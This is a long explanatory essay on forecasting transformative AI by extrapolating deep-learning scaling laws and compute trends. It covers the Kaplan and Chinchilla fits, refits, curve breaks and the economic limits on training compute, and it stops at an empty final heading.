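# Extending deep learning's scaling laws thirty years ahead, and the objection that future paradigms are left out

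## What a thirty-year scaling forecast claims

A scaling forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability by extending a measured pattern. AI models make smaller prediction errors when their developers train them with more computing power, and the errors shrink at a regular rate. The forecaster works out how much computing power the stated level would take, then asks in which year somebody could afford it. Ajeya Cotra wrote the best-known forecast of this kind in 2020, a draft for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy that readers call the biological anchors report. Her median date for transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution, fell around 2050. (The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event as likely as not to have happened.)

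### Training, loss and compute

Nearly all the AI systems in question use deep learning. A deep-learning model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, a number called a parameter or weight. Training sets these numbers automatically. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than a hundred experts contributed, describes how this works: the model processes a very large number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the connections when the model makes mistakes.

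For a language model, the examples are text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the token that actually came next, so lower is better. A loss of 3.0, in the usual units, means the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

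Forecasters measure the computation used in training in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The usual rule of thumb is six FLOP per parameter per token. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of fitting scaling laws, attributes two of the six to the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, and four to the backward pass, in which the algorithm works out how to change each parameter. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text therefore takes 6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰), or 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. By 2025 the largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 800,000 times as much.

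### A power law in numbers

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of many sizes, the smallest with 768 parameters and the largest with 1.5 billion. They found that loss fell along a simple curve as the compute grew, across eight orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). A scaling law is a formula fitted to results like these. It gives a model's loss as a function of its size, its training data or its training compute. The textbook form, as in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), is

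L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss and C the compute. L∞ is the floor on the loss, which exists because even a perfect reader could not fully predict text. A sets the height of the curve, and the exponent α sets how fast it falls. A curve of this shape is called a power law. Subtracting L∞ and plotting the remaining loss against compute on logarithmic axes, where each equal step multiplies the quantity by ten, gives a straight line with slope −α.

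The exponent translates directly into a price. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss above the floor by 10^(−α), as Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, set out. Kaplan and colleagues fitted an exponent of about 0.05 with no floor term, so ten times the compute left 89 percent of the loss. Suppose a model starts at a loss of 3.0:

| Training compute | Loss | Comparable to an even choice among |
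|---|---|---|
| 1× | 3.00 | 20 tokens |
| 10× | 2.67 | 14 or 15 tokens |
| 1,000× | 2.12 | 8 tokens |
| 1,000,000× | 1.50 | 4 or 5 tokens |

Halving the loss takes a millionfold increase in compute. The regularity of the trend attracts forecasters because a straight line is easy to extend. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend at the upper end of their data, but they noted that the line must flatten before the loss reaches zero. Zhao and Ren add that an exponent describes one family of models over the range in which it was measured, and that a new way of training can change both the slope of the line and the loss at which it flattens.

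### From a curve to a date

To turn a loss figure into a date, a forecaster has to add several steps, which are more or less the same in every forecast of this type. The *Direct Approach interactive model*, which the research group Epoch AI published in 2023 and later revised, shows these steps and all the numbers used.

1. Fit a curve. Epoch AI took over an existing scaling law from 2022 in which the loss depends separately on the number of parameters and on the amount of data.
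2. Project the compute. This is the money spent on the largest training run, multiplied by the FLOP that a dollar buys. Epoch AI started from $61 million in 2023 and roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which comes to about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Both terms then grow year by year, up to a limit: spending on one run cannot exceed a set share of world output.
3. Credit better methods. Algorithmic progress means that the same result takes less compute than it used to. Multiplying the physical compute by the gain since a base year gives the effective compute.
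4. Set a threshold, the effective compute at which the goal counts as reached. Epoch AI asked how much text a human judge would have to read before reliably telling the model's scientific writing from an expert's. Its range ran from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, and the scaling law turned that requirement into FLOP. Cotra had used comparisons with brains and evolution for this step.
5. Read off the date, which is the first year in which effective compute exceeds the threshold.
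6. State a range. Epoch AI gave every input a spread of values and ran the model many times with random draws. The share of runs that had passed the threshold by a given year became the probability for that year.

The result was a median of 2029, with a 10 percent chance by 2025 and a 90 percent chance by 2084. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a lay summary of Cotra's report, Holden Karnofsky describes the forecast date as the point when what AI laboratories can spend catches up with the cost of the training run.

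### How an error reaches the date

The test in step 5 compares a product with a threshold, so a tenfold error in the price of compute shifts the forecast date as much as a tenfold error in the gain from better methods or in the threshold. The size of the shift in years depends on how fast effective compute is growing at the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth in training compute for the biggest models at about fivefold a year and the gain from methods at between twofold and sixfold. With the low figure for methods, effective compute grows tenfold a year, and a threshold set a thousand times too low makes the date three years too early. Once growth has slowed to a doubling each year, the same error makes the date ten years too early.

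Mistakes about growth rates are worse, because they compound. If methods yield a sixfold gain each year rather than a twofold one, the total gain is three times as large after one year and about 59,000 times as large after ten. After thirty years the gap would be some fourteen orders of magnitude, more than the span over which Kaplan and colleagues fitted their curve. Epoch AI capped the total gain from methods partly for this reason, but it based the cap on a poll of its own staff.

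*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Epoch AI's model gave a median date of 2036 with its first default inputs in 2023. Within about a year, Epoch AI had revised several inputs and parts of the method, and the median had moved to 2029.

The same post also reports the model's results with inputs from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which subject experts and superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records) estimated, among other things, some of the quantities the model needs. The model gave a 53 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070 with the superforecasters' inputs and 65 percent with the experts'. When a survey after the tournament asked for that probability directly, the superforecasters' answer was 3.75 percent and the experts' was 16 percent. Apparently people can give plausible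 estimates for a model's inputs and still not believe its output.

The doubt most likely belongs at step 4, which has the least data behind it. To convert its reading test into FLOP, Epoch AI had to guess how much slower a human judge is than an ideal one. It guessed a factor of about 53, though 10 and 290 were both well within reason, and called this perhaps the most subjective number in the model. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and staff checked, finds that modest changes to the biological estimates can shift the output of Cotra's model by decades. It also calls the relation between loss and general intelligence unclear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls scaling laws "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees" and says they predict technical measures,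 which may not track usefulness. Its example is GPT-4.5, which improved about as the scaling laws predicted but was discontinued by OpenAI.

A range like Epoch AI's reflects doubt about the forecast's inputs. It does not cover the possibility that the forecast reasons from those inputs through the wrong steps, which is the possibility that arguments about paradigms concern.

### Three things called a paradigm

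People who say that AI needs a new paradigm often mean different things. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a blog post on Astral Codex Ten, frames the question as "how much of a new paradigm do we need?" and lays out present methods as a family tree. Neural networks date to the 1950s, modern deep learning to about 2010, and the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to 2017. A critic may want to replace only the transformer or go back nearly to the first neural networks. Such a change undermines a forecast only if later progress departs from the curve fitted to the old method.

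The smallest change that gets called a new paradigm is a better training recipe, in which the same kind of network learns the same task with, for example, cleaner data or a better optimizer (the procedure that determines how far to adjust each parameter). *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared two common optimizers, and an older and a newer version of the transformer. In both comparisons, the better option reduced the compute needed by roughly the same factor at every scale tested. On logarithmic axes, this shifts the scaling line sideways without changing its slope. A forecast can easily include this kind of change because step 3 already accounts for better methods.

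A new architecture, meaning a different way of wiring the network, can change the slope of the scaling curve. Before the transformer, many language models were LSTMs, which read text one token after another and carry a running memory. Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs predicted as well as transformers near the start of a passage but less well further in. In the 2025 comparison, an LSTM needed about 8 times the transformer's compute to reach an easy loss target and 29 times to reach a harder one. Because the slopes differed, a curve fitted to LSTMs alone would have become less accurate the further it was extended.

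A trend measured across several architectures is more robust. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) pooled 103 transformers with 127 other models and estimated the transformer's advantage at about sevenfold. That was about 20 percent of nine years' gains from better methods, or nearly two years of ordinary progress, and the rate of improvement did not clearly drop afterwards. The sevenfold figure may be low, because the 2025 comparison found a 77-fold advantage at 2017 compute levels. By the same calculation, even that larger advantage is worth only about four years of progress. So a forecast can still hold after a new architecture appears if the trend behind step 3 already includes changes of that size, and if such changes keep arriving about as often as they did.

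A new training signal is harder to fit into the forecast. The signal is whatever the algorithm rewards, and for a decade language models were rewarded mostly for predicting the next token. Developers now also reward models for correct mathematical answers and working programs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since the start of 2025 have come increasingly from this newer kind of training and from extra compute at the time of use. A curve of text-prediction loss against training compute doesn't account for either. To include them, a forecaster must switch to another measure, such as performance on tasks, and fit a new trend to it.

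The largest change would be a replacement for deep learning. Karnofsky mentions, for example, that someone might program the key abilities directly, using far less computation than training does. Fitted curves can't account for such a change, because the scaling laws and the estimates of algorithmic progress are both based only on trained neural networks.

Well-known critics differ on how large a change they want. Astral Codex Ten places the computer scientist Yann LeCun within deep learning because his objection is to language models. He proposes a network that learns abstract representations of the world by observing it, which would change both the architecture and the training signal. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects that deep learning will need to be combined with something else, which would be a more fundamental change.

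### The objection in its two forms

The objection to a thirty-year scaling forecast is that it extends current methods over a period long enough for new ones to appear. In one form, an unforeseen method reaches the goal with much less compute than the threshold requires, so the forecast date is too late. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made this objection to Cotra's report. In the other form, the present curve never reaches the goal, however far it is extended. Reaching it then requires a new method whose arrival no trend line can date, and the forecast date is too early. Karnofsky lists both among the ways the 2020 forecast could be wrong, and Sarma and colleagues argue more generally that extrapolating a trend cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. Both forms could hold at once, since the present curve might stall and a method that needs less compute might appear soon after.

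## Fitting the curve and finding how far it can be trusted

Both forms of the objection concern a part of the curve that nobody has measured. A scaling law can fit every model built so far and still make wrong predictions for 2050, so a forecaster needs to know how researchers arrive at the formula and how far beyond their own data it has stayed accurate.

### From training runs to a formula

Researchers first choose the network design, the training text, the optimizer, and the rules for adjusting the settings as models grow. They then train a series of models, from very small to moderately large, and record each one's final loss. Finally, they pick the form of the formula, usually a power law with a floor, and use a computer to find the constants that bring its predictions closest to the recorded losses.

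*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) describes the standard procedure for finding the constants. A program starts from a few thousand guesses, improves each one in small steps until no small step helps, and keeps the best result. The procedure doesn't show whether a better set of constants lies between the guesses. The ladder also often has only a few dozen runs, and each recorded loss depends partly on chance, since training from a different random starting point would have given a slightly different figure.

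A close fit to the smaller models' losses is weak evidence that the curve will hold for larger models, because the fitting program chose the constants to match those losses. A better test is to use the curve to predict the loss of a larger model, then train that model and compare. If the prediction is accurate, it supports extending the curve only as far as that model's size.

### The laws of 2017, 2020 and 2022

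Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu measured how error falls as training data grows (*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, 2017). They cut large training sets into portions, each about twice the size of the one before, spanning two to three orders of magnitude, and searched for the best network size for each portion. In all four fields they tried, the error followed a power law, but the exponents differed widely. The last column below is calculated from the exponents and assumes that the power law continues to hold.

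| Task and measure | Exponent | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, wrong first guesses | 0.309 | 9 times |
| Speech recognition, wrong characters | 0.299 | 10 times |
| Translation, wrong tokens | 0.128 | about 225 times |
| Predicting the next character, loss | 0.094 | about 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word, loss | 0.066 | about 39,000 times |

Existing theory mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, so these values had to be measured. In 2017, Hestness and colleagues also found that a better architecture lowered the line without making it steeper. Two quite different language networks, for example, had almost exactly the same exponent. This finding was sound for the architectures they could test, but none of those was a transformer, and the 2025 comparison of an LSTM with a transformer found different slopes when it plotted loss against compute.

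Kaplan and colleagues concentrated on one task and mostly one architecture. They trained transformers on up to 23 billion tokens of web text and fitted a separate power law for each input, with exponents of 0.076 for the number of parameters, 0.095 for the amount of data and 0.05 for compute. Changing the network's ratio of width to depth 40-fold moved the loss by only a few percent. They concluded from the fitted laws that someone with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text.

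Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked the same question at the AI company DeepMind with more than 400 models, which ranged from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters and from 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They answered it in several ways. They traced the lowest loss that any of their runs had reached at each level of compute. They also fixed nine compute budgets, the largest 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and varied the size of the model within each. Finally they fitted a formula to all the final losses:

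L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term is the floor, the second is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited training.

The formula implies a best way to split any compute budget between model size and training text. Compute is about 6 × N × D, so at a fixed budget, a model one percent larger must be trained on about one percent less text. At the best split, such a small trade doesn't change the loss, which happens when the size term times its exponent equals the data term times its exponent. Solving for N gives a model size that grows with compute to the power 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.45. The other two methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.49, while Kaplan and colleagues had found 0.73. On Hoffmann's figures, ten times the compute should go to a model roughly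 three times larger, trained on roughly three times as much text.

To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same computing budget as DeepMind's Gopher, which was nearly 200 times the largest of their nine earlier budgets. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a standard collection, and it scored 67.6 percent against Gopher's 60.0 on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects.

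This result supported the split strongly but the formula less so. It compared only two models, at one budget, and showed which was better, but a forecaster needs to know how low the loss will go. Chinchilla also used a newer optimizer, which lowered the loss on its own in the same group's smaller trials.

### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

Both groups trained transformers on web text and got smooth curves. They gave different advice because their training recipes differed in ways that looked minor at the time.

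One difference was the learning-rate schedule, which sets how far the optimizer moves the parameters at each step. The steps normally shrink toward the end of training, and a run that stops while they are still large ends with a higher loss than one whose steps have already shrunk. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule length for all their models. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, losses measured partway through such runs made training on less text look worse than it is. This contributed to the advice to put most new compute into larger models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, similarly traces the bias to extrapolation from the early part of training.

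The groups also used different ranges of model sizes. Many of Kaplan's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of Hoffmann's had more than 500 million. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the best-loss curve bends slightly, so lines fitted to the lowest, middle and highest thirds of their points have different slopes. Extrapolating from small models therefore gives a different estimate of the best model size than extrapolating from larger ones. They left this bend out of their own formula too, and warned that they might still be overestimating the best size for large budgets.

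Mlodozeniec and Frei list several causes that later researchers have found for conflicts between scaling laws, including differences in how to count FLOP and which parameters to include. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers, while Hoffmann and colleagues included it. In one of Kaplan's small models, with two layers, the table has about 16 times as many parameters as the rest of the network. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it adds about 5 percent. Including the table therefore makes the parameter counts of small models much larger but barely changes those of large ones, which changes the slope of any line fitted through them.

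A scaling law describes one training recipe, including how its quantities are counted. Kaplan's curve accurately described Kaplan's runs, but it would have been a poor forecast of what the same compute could achieve two years later. The switch to Hoffmann's split counts as algorithmic progress, even though it needed no new architecture or training signal.

The corrected advice has held up fairly well. Mlodozeniec and Frei cite *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) for the finding that the recommended ratio of data to parameters, usually given as 20 tokens per parameter, holds despite most of these discrepancies. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that this ratio is best only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. A developer who expects many users may prefer a smaller model trained on far more tokens, because it is cheaper to run.

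### One set of runs, two sets of constants

Changes of recipe are not the only reason for two laws to differ. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce Hoffmann's formula from Hoffmann's own runs. They did not have the raw data, so they recovered 245 runs from a published chart, reading each loss from the colour of its dot. They set aside five outliers and fitted the same kind of formula to the rest:

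L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

The refitted constants clearly differ from the originals and follow the recovered losses much more closely. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the difference to two causes. Hoffmann's paper had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 percent for a typical training set. The program that searched for the constants had also stopped too early, because it averaged the errors across runs instead of summing them. Hoffmann's team confirmed this. The early stop also explains why the original paper gave such a narrow range for the model-size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, which would have taken some 600,000 training runs to justify.

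How much does the difference matter? At the size of Chinchilla, very little. Multiply both inputs by 10,000, however, and the two formulas part:

| | Hoffmann's formula | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| Size term at 70 billion parameters | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Data term at 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| **Loss for Chinchilla** | **1.94** | **1.97** |
| **Loss with both inputs 10,000 times larger** | **1.71** | **1.82** |

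The larger model would take 100 million times Chinchilla's compute. At the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, that is between eleven and twelve years away, well inside a thirty-year forecast. By then the gap between the two predictions has grown from 0.04 to 0.12. Hoffmann's formula predicts a total improvement of 0.23, so the gap is about half the improvement. The refit predicts a smaller improvement of 0.15, and the gap is more than three-quarters of that.

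Most of the gap comes from the difference between the two floors. With inputs this large, the size and data terms almost vanish, so each formula predicts a loss only slightly above its first constant, the floor. The chart's colour scale ends at a loss of 2.00, so no run in the data came near either floor. The fitting program estimated the floor from how the curve flattened at much higher losses.

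This difference would greatly affect a forecast that sets the threshold as a loss. Hoffmann's fit reaches a loss of 1.81 with roughly 100 times Chinchilla's compute, which would take about three years. Under the refit, no amount of compute is enough, even though it uses the same formula and the same experiments. Whether a difference of this size in loss would mean much for what a model can do is a separate question.

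The refit is probably better than Hoffmann's printed formula, since it uses the data properly and implies about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with Hoffmann's other methods. The printed formula implies about 70. But the refit is still uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues put the standard error of the floor at 0.03, and for training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, their fit is compatible with anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

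### Fits that the data cannot tell apart

Mlodozeniec and Frei looked for the same problem in work without an obvious mistake, unlike the Chinchilla episode, which could be read as a programming slip, now corrected. They fitted Hoffmann's kind of formula in the standard way to each of four ladders from published work. For each ladder, they then searched for other sets of constants that matched it at least as well, and chose those with the highest and lowest predictions at 300 times the ladder's largest training compute.

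For a given target loss, the rival fits' estimates of the compute required differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the ladder. That difference equals one to a little over two years of growth if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and four to seven years if it only doubles each year.

Some of this spread reflects poor searching. The standard fits missed the best possible match by between 2 and 180 percent, and a better search would rule out some of the rivals but would not eliminate the spread. On an artificial ladder, where Mlodozeniec and Frei could prove how close each fit came to the best, two fits within 1 percent of it still differed 75-fold in the compute required. The same proof for the real ladders would have taken more compute than they had, so the true spread may be wider than the one they found.

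These tests extrapolate only a modest distance for a long forecast. At fivefold growth a year, a factor of 300 takes about three and a half years. A single fit can be accurate over that distance. One of the four ladders comes from Delphi, a 2026 project whose report is titled *Scaling laws that extrapolate 300x past the fit*. Such a success is good evidence for that fit, but it doesn't mean that the ladder alone could have identified it beforehand.

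A close fit also doesn't show how far a curve can be trusted. *Skaling* (2026) compares formulas on runs inside the fitted range and on runs far outside it. In two of its comparisons, Hoffmann's form accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation in the loss, yet its errors on the farthest runs were about three times as large as its errors inside the range in one comparison and about six times as large in the other. In one of these comparisons, a rival form with one more exponent nearly halved the error inside the range but barely changed the error on the farthest runs. Elsewhere in the same tests, the rival form cut the error on the farthest runs to about a sixth. Someone comparing only how well the two forms fit could not have known which outcome to expect.

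### Breaks in the curve

The true curve may change slope partway, rather than follow the single power law with a floor assumed so far. Hestness and colleagues saw this in image recognition. With fewer than about 25 training images per category, their networks did no better than guessing, and more data made almost no difference. Beyond that point, the error began to fall along a straight line. A researcher with only the smaller data sets would have concluded that more data does not help.

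Caballero and colleagues proposed a formula for such cases in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022). It joins several power laws end to end at bends, called breaks, which can be smooth or sharp. They report that a few breaks usually suffice and that the formula extrapolates well. They also note that with enough breaks it can fit any smooth curve, so a good fit alone means little.

A simple case with one break shows the difficulty for a forecaster:

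L(C) = L∞ + b × C^(−0.05) × (1 + C/d)^0.04

Here b sets the height of the curve and d is the compute at which the break occurs. When C is far below d, the last factor is almost exactly 1, and the loss above the floor falls with Kaplan's exponent of 0.05. When C is far above d, the two powers combine and the exponent drops to 0.01, so the loss nearly stops falling.

Suppose the largest model in the ladder uses one hundredth of the compute at the break. The last factor is then 1.01^0.04, which raises the loss above the floor by 0.04 percent. If the loss above the floor is 0.25, the change is 0.0001, which is a hundredth of the precision with which Besiroglu and colleagues could read Hoffmann's chart and too small for any fit to detect. But with a million times the largest model's compute, 72 percent of the loss above the floor remains, whereas the unbroken law predicts 50 percent.

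A break that steepens the curve leaves as faint a trace in earlier data as one that flattens it, so data from below the break can't support or weaken either form of the objection. A more flexible formula doesn't help, because the runs contain no information about where the next bend lies. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) calls such extrapolations "inherently uncertain" and criticises methods that return only a single curve.

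Researchers can't always tell what a bend in the curve means. In the language experiments of Hestness and colleagues, the largest networks began to drift above the line, which looked like the start of a plateau, but better optimizer settings closed much of the gap. Kaplan and colleagues had a lump in their curve where one-layer networks gave way to two-layer ones, and they left the one-layer networks out of the fit. That was reasonable, but it meant the straight line described only the data they had judged to belong to it.

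Sometimes fitted laws contradict each other when extended far enough. Kaplan and colleagues advised increasing training data only slowly as compute grows. At that rate, the data law allows the loss to fall with compute with an exponent of only about 0.03, while the compute law predicts an exponent of 0.05. The two curves must therefore cross, and past the crossing the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data could support. Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at roughly 10²⁴ FLOP, give or take an order of magnitude, and wrote that their laws must fail at or before that point.

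Gopher and Chinchilla, at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, were already close to this limit, and the largest runs of 2025 exceeded it about a hundredfold, yet progress continued. The contradiction depended on data growing slowly, and Hoffmann's split makes data grow much faster. The old law was right about a limit of its own training recipe, and developers got past it by changing the recipe. The next section covers whether the supply of text can keep pace.

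### A forecast of limits from 2020

Extrapolation can also support the claim that progress is about to stall. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), published the same year as Cotra's report, Thompson and colleagues argued that deep learning's gains had come from enormous increases in computing power, just as hardware improvements were slowing. They concluded that limits on compute would soon constrain a range of applications and would put important benchmark milestones out of reach "if current trajectories hold".

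Image recognition shows why such a conclusion was plausible. With Hestness's exponent of 0.309, a tenfold reduction in wrong first guesses on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, takes about 1,700 times as many images. The best network size also grows, in proportion to the amount of data raised to the power 0.573. If the compute per image is proportional to network size, total compute has to rise by a factor of more than 100,000. This is a rough estimate from the 2017 exponents, not Thompson's own calculation, but any shallow power law leads to a similarly steep increase in compute.

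The trajectories did not hold, at least for language benchmarks. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted, on average, that the best MMLU score in June 2023 would be 63.4 percent. Chinchilla beat that in March 2022 with no more compute than Gopher had used. Developers also later spent far more on computing. Thompson and colleagues had partly expected the change in method, writing that the limits would push the field toward techniques that need less compute. But their projection of unreachable milestones assumed that future progress would come at the efficiency of existing methods, the same assumption Yudkowsky criticised in Cotra's forecast.

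## Projecting compute and data over thirty years

The projection of Thompson and colleagues went wrong partly because developers later spent far more on computing. A forecaster who wants a date therefore has to project how much compute the largest training runs will use, as well as the loss curve. Since 2020 the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a statistics page updated in November 2026. Thirty more years at that rate would multiply compute by about 10²¹. No economy could pay for that, so the forecaster has to separate the growth into its components and estimate how long each can last.

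### Spending, price and the length of a run

A training run's compute is its cost multiplied by chip performance per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that training cost grows 3.5-fold a year and that chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Together these imply that compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured fivefold growth, and spending accounts for about three-quarters of that growth on a logarithmic scale. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that cost had grown more slowly, by 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a range of 2.0 to 2.9. The period and the choice of models evidently matter, but in both estimates spending rose faster than chips improved.

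A second way to split the same growth is into more chips, faster chips and longer training runs. Epoch AI estimated that since 2018 the number of chips has grown 1.69-fold a year, the speed of each chip 1.41-fold and the length of the run 1.53-fold. (Their product is 3.6, below the 4.2-fold growth in total compute, because some models lack one or more of these figures.) More chips and longer runs both cost more, so the first split counts them under spending.

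Run length will probably stop growing first, because a longer run must start earlier, which commits the developer to older chips and methods. Suppose a run of L years must finish on a fixed date, while chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g. The useful compute is then proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is greatest when L = 1/g. If methods improve threefold a year and price-performance improves 1.35-fold, g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.40, and the best length is about 0.71 years.

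That matches Epoch AI's estimate of 8.6 months for the longest sensible training run, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. On its figures, run length has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and would reach this limit around May 2027, give or take about two years. Once runs stop getting longer, growth in compute drops from fivefold a year to about 3.6-fold, unless developers add chips faster.

### Limits on money, chips and power

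Spending on training can't grow faster than the economy for long. If a training run costs $1 billion and the cost rises 3.5-fold a year, a run ten years later would cost about $276 trillion, more than the world produces in a year.

Investors are likely to slow down well before that. Epoch AI's September 2025 essay *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that they will wait to see the returns from each expansion before paying for the next. The wait gets longer as projects grow. A developer can rent $30 million worth of chips almost at once, but a new data center takes one to two years, and an investment of around $300 billion may require new chip factories, which take four to five years. Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait. In its example, a trillion-dollar computing cluster would arrive around 2030 if OpenAI's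 growth simply continued, but the longer waits delay it to about 2035.

The delay could be smaller. xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, and even according to the 2025 essay, developers could sustain fivefold growth in training compute for another year or two by devoting a larger share of their chips to training. Spending also had not slowed by late 2026. The essay assumed that OpenAI's computing grew 2.2-fold a year, but Epoch AI's *AI scaling* (November 2026) estimates that compute spending is growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion in a single quarter.

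Capital spending is getting harder to fund from ordinary income, though. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to draw on savings or outside investors.

Chip supply is a separate limit. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, supply in 2025 was limited by high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging (the step that joins memory and processors into one unit) rather than by the processors themselves.

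Training runs can grow faster than the total supply only by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025, so a larger share could give them at most a one-time three- to fivefold increase. If their training compute grows fivefold a year and supply grows 2.5-fold, they will reach that limit in about two years. They also have some room to shift compute within their own budgets to final training runs, which use only a minority of their research and development compute.

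Data centers also need electricity. AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to what New York state uses, and the largest single sites are approaching one gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes. Large power plants in the United States have taken two to six years to build. These waits do not rule out growth. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and planned sites would nearly maintain that pace up to January 2028. No comparable list of planned sites exists for the 2030s.

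### The 2018 trend

An earlier trend in training compute was even steeper. In 2018, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, and AlphaGo Zero, a system that taught itself the board game Go. It had doubled every 3.4 months, which is more than tenfold growth a year. OpenAI thought the trend could last several more years, but warned that cost would eventually limit the number of chips and physics would limit the efficiency of each chip.

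Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated that the largest AI experiments would become too expensive even for the United States in five or six years. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million and assumed that the country would spend at most one percent of its national income, or $200 billion, on a single experiment. Even with falling chip prices, the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

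Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, repeated the exercise with the rental prices of chips. At constant prices, a training run on the trend line would cost more than a year of the Apollo program, about $450 billion in today's economy, by October 2024. One more doubling would bring the cost to nearly a trillion dollars in early 2025, and by June 2026 it would exceed the gross domestic product (GDP) of the United States. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would pass American GDP in May 2027, only eleven months later.

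Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, observed that readers commonly took the trend as a sign that extremely capable AI was near, although the same data also supported the opposite conclusion. Some argued that AI would enter a long slump by 2025 unless it had already reached human level, because nobody would pay a trillion dollars for a training run.

Training compute fell below the 2018 trend earlier than the budget arithmetic required. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days (a petaFLOPS-day is 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP), less than a fifth of what the trend predicted for its release date. A forum post titled *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* counted less than one doubling in the compute of the largest runs between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the previous three years. The largest runs kept growing, but more slowly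 than the 2018 trend. The largest known run listed by Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The 2018 trend would have put the record some 900 times higher by then.

The affordability argument was right about the trend line but wrong about what came after it. Part of the mistake was in the measured growth rate, which included a cheap early phase that researchers could go through only once. Most results before 2014 used one to eight chips, and moving to hundreds cost little by the standards of a large company. The line was also too steep because it ended on AlphaGo Zero, which was unusually expensive for its time. Epoch AI later found that compute growth for the leading models had slowed to 4.2-fold a year after about 2018.

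The other mistake was to assume that compute would stop growing once it could no longer grow at the old rate. Compute has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020, about two-thirds of the old speed on a logarithmic scale, and a developer can afford that pace for many more years. Developers also used each FLOP better, for example through Hoffmann's split between model size and text, so progress needed less compute than the pessimists had assumed.

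### Nesov's slowdown after 2028

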